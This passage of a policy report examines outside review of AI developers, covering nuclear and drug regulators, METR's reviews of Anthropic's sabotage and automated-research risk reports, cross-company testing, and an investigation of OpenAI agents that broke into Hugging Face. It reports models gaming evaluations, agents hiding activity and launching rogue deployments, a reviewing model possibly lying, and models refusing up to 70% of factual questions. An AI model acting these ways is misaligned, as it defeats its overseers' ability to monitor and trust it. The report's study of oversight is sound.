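The accident had causes besides reporting lines. Warwick reports that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. The board also criticised the agency's tight schedules and its overconfidence, which a safety office with its own budget might have shared.

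### The nuclear regulator's procedure for disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power stations, has written procedures for employees who think the agency is wrong. In a process called non-concurrence, an employee whose signature is needed on a draft decision can refuse to sign and attach their reasons. Managers must respond before issuing the document.

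If the agency has already made its decision, an employee can submit a differing professional opinion:

1. The employee describes the agency's position in writing, explains what is wrong with it and says what could happen if it stays the same.
2. A programme manager checks that the complaint concerns the agency's work and isn't, for example, a dispute about pay.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel of three people to examine it. The employee proposes candidates for one of the places.
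4. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the concerns, investigates them and gives the senior manager a report.
5. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it to the employee in writing.
6. An employee who still disagrees can appeal, in most cases to the NRC's most senior staff official. After the case closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the documents.

Steps 4 and 5 would be valuable to an outside reviewer of an AI model. The summary in step 4 prevents the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. In step 5 somebody has to answer, which Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers don't require.

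Michael Peck used the procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast. After geologists found another earthquake fault nearby, he argued that the station should shut down until its owner could show that important equipment would survive the stronger shaking the fault might cause. The panel disagreed. The agency held that the station had already been shown to withstand an even stronger earthquake from a different fault. Peck appealed and lost in September 2014, and the NRC published the file.

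Peck lost his appeal, but anyone can now read his argument next to the agency's reply and judge which is better. The critics of the W76 warhead didn't get a public record like that. Peck's case took more than a year from his submission to the end of his appeal, and the station kept running in the meantime. Many AI models have successors within a few months, so a developer that copied the procedure would have to set much shorter deadlines or rely mainly on non-concurrence, which comes before the decision.

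The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use the procedure. That rule probably works best against obvious punishments such as dismissal, because it is much harder to prove that a manager gave someone a dull assignment or a slightly worse appraisal for objecting. Most members of the panel also have to keep working at the agency they are judging.

### Aducanumab: a vote without power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, often asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it doesn't have to follow. In November 2020 it asked one of these committees about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen.

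Biogen had run two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. When it analysed the complete data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. FDA clinical staff found the successful trial persuasive, while the agency's statistical reviewer did not.

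The committee sided with the statistician. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain on whether the successful trial, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain on whether to treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021, but for a different reason. US law allows "accelerated approval" of a drug for a serious disease if it changes a biological marker in a way reasonably likely to help patients. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA accepted that the trials left the benefit to patients uncertain, but argued that the effect on amyloid was enough for accelerated approval, that patients had few other options, and that Biogen would have to run another trial to confirm the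 benefit.

Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned from the committee within days. Knopman hadn't taken part in the vote because he had worked on one of the trials. The critics pointed out that earlier drugs had reduced amyloid without helping patients, and that about a third of patients on the high dose had developed swelling in the brain, though often without symptoms. They also objected to the procedure. The FDA had told the committee in November that it wasn't relying on amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so the committee never voted on the argument the agency eventually used.

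Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients received it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

That trial never finished, so nobody knows whether the committee was right about aducanumab. The FDA's argument about amyloid looks somewhat better now than it did in 2021. A similar drug, lecanemab, removed amyloid and modestly slowed decline in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. But even if the agency guessed well, it relied on an argument that it hadn't asked its advisers about.

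An AI developer could do this without meaning to. Suppose reviewers reject its claim that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might then release the model on the grounds that its safeguards, which the reviewers have never tested, will block requests for such help. A simple rule would prevent this. If the reason for a release changes after the review, the reviewers get to examine the new reason before the model is released. They would need only the power to delay the release briefly, not a veto.

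The resignations publicised the disagreement but removed three sceptics from the committee. A reviewer can resign only once, so resigning is a poor substitute for a right to have dissent answered.

### How far the numbers and the cases go

The statistics support fairly narrow conclusions. In factory audits, auditors reported slightly fewer violations when they were familiar with the site or when the supplier paid, and many fewer when they were inexperienced. In US company audits, quality didn't visibly decline within a five-year term, and the first year with a new firm was often difficult. None of these studies measured what happens to reviewers who object, or whether anyone listens to them.

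The only evidence on the effects of reporting lines comes from cases such as Columbia and aducanumab, which people remember because they went badly or caused a public row. Dozens of safety offices may have depended on the programmes they check without any disaster, and so never been the subject of a famous report. The cases therefore can't show how often a bad reporting line causes harm, or how much a better one would help. They are more useful for finding specific weaknesses in a set of rules, such as letting a decision-maker refuse the tests a critic needs or change the argument after the critics have voted.

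## METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Reviewers of AI models have already run into several of these difficulties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk between October 2025 and November 2026. It usually accepted the company's conclusion that a risk was low but criticised the evidence or reasoning behind it. Over that period, Anthropic let METR see far more and gave up a right to block publication. But it kept the right to remove confidential material, and in November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

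### A reviewer that charges no fee

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It tries to determine whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them. It separated from the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, around the end of 2023. Much of its work is testing models, sometimes before release, and it has also published a report covering four companies. When it reviews a risk report, METR instead reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it.

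METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. AI companies do give it what it describes as a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for use of their models.

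Unlike the factory auditors in Gujarat, METR has no fee to lose, but it could lose its access to unreleased models and internal data, which it can't get anywhere else. Donors might also lose interest in METR if companies stopped giving it access.

METR also helped develop the kind of policy it now reviews. In 2023 it described the basic parts of a responsible scaling policy and explained why it found the idea promising. Many developers have since adopted such policies. Because of this work, METR understands Anthropic's reasoning well, but it is also more likely than a complete outsider to share any mistaken assumptions behind that reasoning.

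### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial risk report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

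In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about what Anthropic's tests could detect. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, presumably reasoning that it does not write out, without this becoming obvious in the tests. METR considered this unlikely because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Both reasons get weaker as models improve. METR also warned that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

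The next review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it worried about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

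For this review, METR (2026) could draw on its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's evidence. It also relied on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and said it would have been less confident otherwise. It makes sense to consider that record, but reviewers can't have it before a release, and it is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If each of four models had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be an 81% chance (0.95⁴) that none of them did.

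Anthropic revised the sabotage report before METR published its verdict, so METR reviewed the February 11 version and a March 3 revision separately and told readers to rely on its review of the earlier one. Reviewing both versions is a small but useful safeguard. If the reviewer discussed only the corrected report, outsiders would not learn how good the original was.

Later that month METR published the results of a more practical exercise, red-teaming in the usual AI sense. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A company can reproduce and fix a vulnerability, so such findings are easier to settle than a disagreement about evaluation awareness.

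### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR and Anthropic disagreed more sharply in May 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic considered whether Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, could automate research and development in any field. A model that could do this might greatly speed up the creation of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from such automation as very low.

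The rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Five initially gave a different answer from the one Anthropic relied on, and one never directly answered. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a no.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse choice of answers, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A short calculation shows how little 16 people can establish. If *n* randomly chosen employees all say no, the largest share of their colleagues who might still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *u* that satisfies

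(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With *n* = 16, *u* is about 17%, so even if all 16 people had answered no, as many as one employee in six could have disagreed. In fact, five of the 16 (31%) first gave a different answer. If Anthropic went back only to people who had given a worrying answer, the follow-up could only have reduced the number of worrying answers. A perfect survey would still have measured what staff believed about the model rather than what it can do.

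METR also objected that the argument missed the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. AI could make researchers much faster without replacing them, and that could be dangerous too. By the autumn, METR was trying to measure this partial speed-up at Anthropic.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to rely on. It agreed mainly because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. These reasons make METR's verdict more informative than a yes-or-no vote like the one on aducanumab, but a company could easily misuse the verdict by truthfully announcing that METR agreed with it and leaving out the reasons.

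The review ran from March 6 to May 8, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use, so its findings could not have affected the original decision to release the model. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and it published an updated review covering the expected changes alongside the original review. No rule required Anthropic to respond, so a correction would have been more than the reviewers were entitled to, though recounting a survey is much easier than replacing it with better evidence.

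Some of that better evidence may already have existed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied on internal tests of research ability and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, which its report only summarised. METR had seen some of this material in other joint work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

The appendix to the updated review also discloses that Anthropic had a publication veto and did not use it. To its credit, the company let METR publish the finding that its evidence was inadequate. A veto still makes the whole series of reviews harder to interpret. Suppose that 30 of every 100 reviews are critical and a developer blocks half of those. Readers then see 85 reviews, of which only 15, or 18%, are critical. They can't correct for this unless the reviewer is allowed to announce that the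 developer blocked something. Even if the developer never uses its veto, a reviewer may soften a text to avoid it.

METR kept its role after this criticism, and by August it had people working inside Anthropic with much deeper access. This is the best evidence so far that a reviewer can embarrass the company and be invited back. But it is only one case, and METR agreed with the main conclusion when it made its criticism in May.

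### The terms of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic gave details on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's team was the first to get this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

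Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information. It also expects evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

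METR's own principles, published a day earlier, allow it to disclose whether a developer has used its redaction right and whether any finding depends significantly on what the developer removed. This solves much of the problem with a veto, because readers who can't see the missing evidence can still learn that it is missing and how much it matters.

Anthropic wrote that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. An evaluator who works in its offices with access to internal systems can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report, and can ask staff about them. But Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Such tests will be especially hard to provide if only people working inside Anthropic can repeat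 them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had begun its most ambitious assessment before Anthropic announced these terms. From August 12 to October 29, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse the data.

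METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this.

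On November 5 METR published this assessment together with a shorter document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The shorter document concerned Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had reviewed another chapter of that report in October. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

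METR could say this partly because it had read the private version of the report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

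The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's own estimates, so the public wording made the result look much firmer than it was. Anthropic may have been reporting its best estimate, but a reader of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was, and a reviewer who saw only that version could not have pointed this out.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommended that it at least request one next time. METR's review came out of METR's wider assessment instead. The Trust's power to request a review therefore remains unused, although it is the only route to a review that doesn't depend on Anthropic's executives wanting one.

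On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not observed this level in current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and more, and a company selling shares has its own legal reasons to disclose such things.

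### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

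The reason Anthropic gave is serious. If competitors could learn from a report how to speed up research with AI, publishing it could increase the danger that METR was there to measure. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders who can't see the removed material can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence also allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. One honest reviewer may be enough when evidence is clear, but it helps to have several groups examine evidence that experts could reasonably interpret differently. The redactions left only METR and Anthropic able to examine this evidence. In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, had made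 a broader case for publishing such evidence.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, about the redactions. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for either the complete text by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction.

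White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline. The letter described the omitted information as highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess, but did not go through the redactions one by one.

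In a reply the same day, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

This second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic has given, because a committee of MPs does not compete with the company. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or about other countries' parliaments making the same demand. The US weapons programme has faced a similar conflict for decades, and Congress still receives the laboratory directors' letters unaltered, in classified form. A committee might also struggle to interpret data that METR's own researchers disagreed about. The AI Security Institute, named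 in White's letter as a partner on safety, would probably be better placed to check METR's interpretation and tell the committee whether it is sound.

### Friends, funders and revocable access

Some critics doubt that METR could restrain Anthropic even with full access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, too small, and entirely dependent on its goodwill.

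METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties of this kind would have to withdraw from the audit. The essay also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits to having no proof.

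METR's published policies address part of this. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The RAND grant is also a fairly small part of its income, at most about a seventh of the $71 million METR had raised by August. The free tokens are a more direct benefit. Gyges values them in the millions of dollars and points out that they are the main product the companies sell.

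The social ties seem more worrying than the money. METR has published unflattering findings about Anthropic, so it is evidently not afraid to criticise the company. But friends can criticise details of each other's work while sharing the same overall view. They may not notice that friendship is affecting their judgement, like the forensic experts who favoured the side they thought had hired them. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low. An accurate reviewer would have agreed if the risk really was low, but so would a sympathetic one. The best way to find out which explanation is right would be to give the same evidence to a capable team with no friends at Anthropic.

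Gyges's point about size is also hard to dismiss. METR had about 35 employees when the essay appeared, while Anthropic had thousands. Six embedded reviewers are about a sixth of METR's staff, and placing six in each of four companies would take more than two-thirds of them. METR can hire more people with its new money, but it will often compete for them with the companies it reviews, which can pay far more.

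METR lacks the power of the bank supervisors it has been compared to. Bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank can't dismiss them for being difficult. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can't compel Anthropic to answer a question or delay a release. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the right to publish doesn't remove these limits.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about disasters caused by AI. Those critics might expect an evaluator to exaggerate the danger, while Gyges expects METR to go easy on Anthropic. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. METR could do that without anyone's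 permission, and the results would be useful to both kinds of critics.

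## Reviews by governments, by rival developers and across several companies

Rival developers need Anthropic's goodwill less than METR does, and governments need it even less. Both have tested frontier models, and METR has spread its dependence across four companies by reviewing them at once. But the only outside objections known to have delayed a release came from the US government, in June 2026.

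### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. This is the closest the AI industry has come to the reviews at the weapons laboratories, because the reviewers build the same kind of system and know how it tends to fail. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

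OpenAI sent requests to Anthropic's Claude models through a public API and could read reasoning that the models wrote out before answering. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their own models that would have interfered with the tests. This kind of access lets a reviewer see how a model behaves, but not how the developer trained it or why they thought it was safe to release.

Livermore's assessment teams get far more evidence than OpenAI and Anthropic had when they reviewed each other's models, and the teams' findings feed into the Los Alamos director's annual letter. Neither company was waiting for the results of those reviews to make a release decision.

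Both companies published their findings on August 27, 2025. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping a password secret and at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time and were often wrong when they did answer. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found none of the OpenAI models it tested seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

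Good scores in these tests could be misleading. In one test, OpenAI took conversations that its human testers had developed to get OpenAI's own models to break their instructions, and replayed them to the Claude models, which resisted them better than o3 did. OpenAI said this was to be expected, because the testers had aimed the attacks at its own models and Claude might have weaknesses that they didn't test. OpenAI mostly reused its existing tests with minimal adjustments, but a reviewer with more time would have developed new attacks against Claude.

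Each company knew that the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be polite. Still, there is no sign that OpenAI treated Claude unfairly. When OpenAI noticed that its automated grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test, it accounted for them and reported that Claude did as well as o3.

OpenAI also answered Anthropic's criticism in public. Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to doing the same for its own outside reviewers. OpenAI agreed that its models could improve on resisting misuse and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and said that GPT-5 had already improved on both. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, so Anthropic published its findings too late to affect the launch.

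Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have repeated their joint test. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists its alignment team's work up to July 2026, includes no second one. Soon after the first test, Anthropic withdrew the special access it had given OpenAI in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A reviewer that is also a competitor can lose its access for reasons unrelated to the review.

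Anthropic still tests its rivals' models on its own. In July 2026 it published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud or otherwise misbehaved. A developer doesn't need a rival's permission to test a model that is already on sale, but by then the results can't inform the decision to release it.

### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, before the models reached the public.

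Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

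METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to stop.

The exercise covered the companies' internal use of AI rather than their launches. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than reviews of a single model at its public release. The later break-in at Hugging Face supports that argument, since OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible for most of it. The drawback is that no decision has to wait for a periodic review. METR published its report about two months after the assessment period ended, and it expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

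The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had worse terms for its review of Anthropic's risk report that same month, because Anthropic could have blocked the review.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Any reviewer could include a similar statement without burdening the developer. But METR alone judged what was important. It also left out some interesting supporting details at the companies' request, without noting the individual cuts.

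The weakest term allowed a company to leave for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until the company had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left after reading its private report. The option also gives companies some influence even if none of them uses it, because a reviewer who wants to keep a company in the project has a reason to be gentle with it.

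METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

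Leaving out a claim that you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons between companies has a bigger downside. A board that learned its company monitored its agents worse than three competitors did would have a strong reason to act, and the competitors would have already shown that better monitoring was possible. But a ranking might have persuaded the worst company to leave, and because companies could withdraw silently, it could have done so unnoticed. METR could fix much of this by publishing a list of participants at the start, which would make any withdrawal visible.

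METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

### An investigation after the harm

OpenAI brought in outside reviewers after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and was under contract to METR.

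They agreed the terms with OpenAI on July 29, about two weeks after the attack ended. The investigation covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

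OpenAI also set the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out similar behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it was investigating the incident or what it planned to fix. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. These questions would matter most to someone deciding whether to let OpenAI's staff use the next model.

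Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers more access when they pointed out gaps. They first had two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI then invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning. They spent six days there in total and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

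Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the material was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages to one another at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the messages. If they had found all 100, the missing share would be no more than about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for Anthropic's staff survey. Other reviewers should copy this check, because a developer that chooses the evidence can mislead them without lying, and checking a random sample for gaps takes little effort.

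But the reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but using one would have required OpenAI to let its confidential transcripts leave its systems or to bring a competitor's model inside.

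OpenAI paid no fee but provided about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models. It could redact anything non-public, and it commented on the review's structure, emphasis and tone. The private version of the review quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

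The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next serious incident, and they write that this affected their judgement calls while drafting. Because investigations are voluntary, a reviewer who embarrasses OpenAI might also lose the chance to investigate an incident at Google. A requirement to investigate every serious incident would remove this problem, because reviewers would no longer depend on developers to invite them.

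METR had proposed something similar in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. OpenAI published its own account on August 26, the same day as the reviewers, and credited their work with informing its analysis. The reviewers had not seen that account and could not vouch for it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

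### What government testers can see and publish

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has usually tested new models before their public release. Its access depends on the developers' agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first.

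OpenAI and Anthropic had already launched the models on September 22. If the reports are right, the models went on sale without the institute's tests, so the institute evidently could not delay them. By October 11 the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had lost its access without offending anyone, and regained it because the White House reversed its position.

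The institute can publish at least some of its findings. Wijk and colleagues cite its public report on agents that behaved in unauthorised ways during its cybersecurity tests.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it unreleased versions of their models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. It mainly tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind,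 Microsoft, and xAI*). Testers there can presumably use secret knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit like METR could not.

The public sees little of this work. In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that the centre had published as recently as May 1.

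President Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It told officials to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
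- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later, so the total delay can be longer (Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). But a developer can skip the process. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It does not require the government to give its verdict or the developer to respond. It also focuses on hacking, so a model that was poor at cyberattacks but good at deceiving its developers might never qualify.

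Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he didn't want to endanger the US lead over China. PBS News reported that some in the industry had expected a review period longer than 30 days. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the framework was finished, but the White House still had not released it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework gives government testers any way to object.

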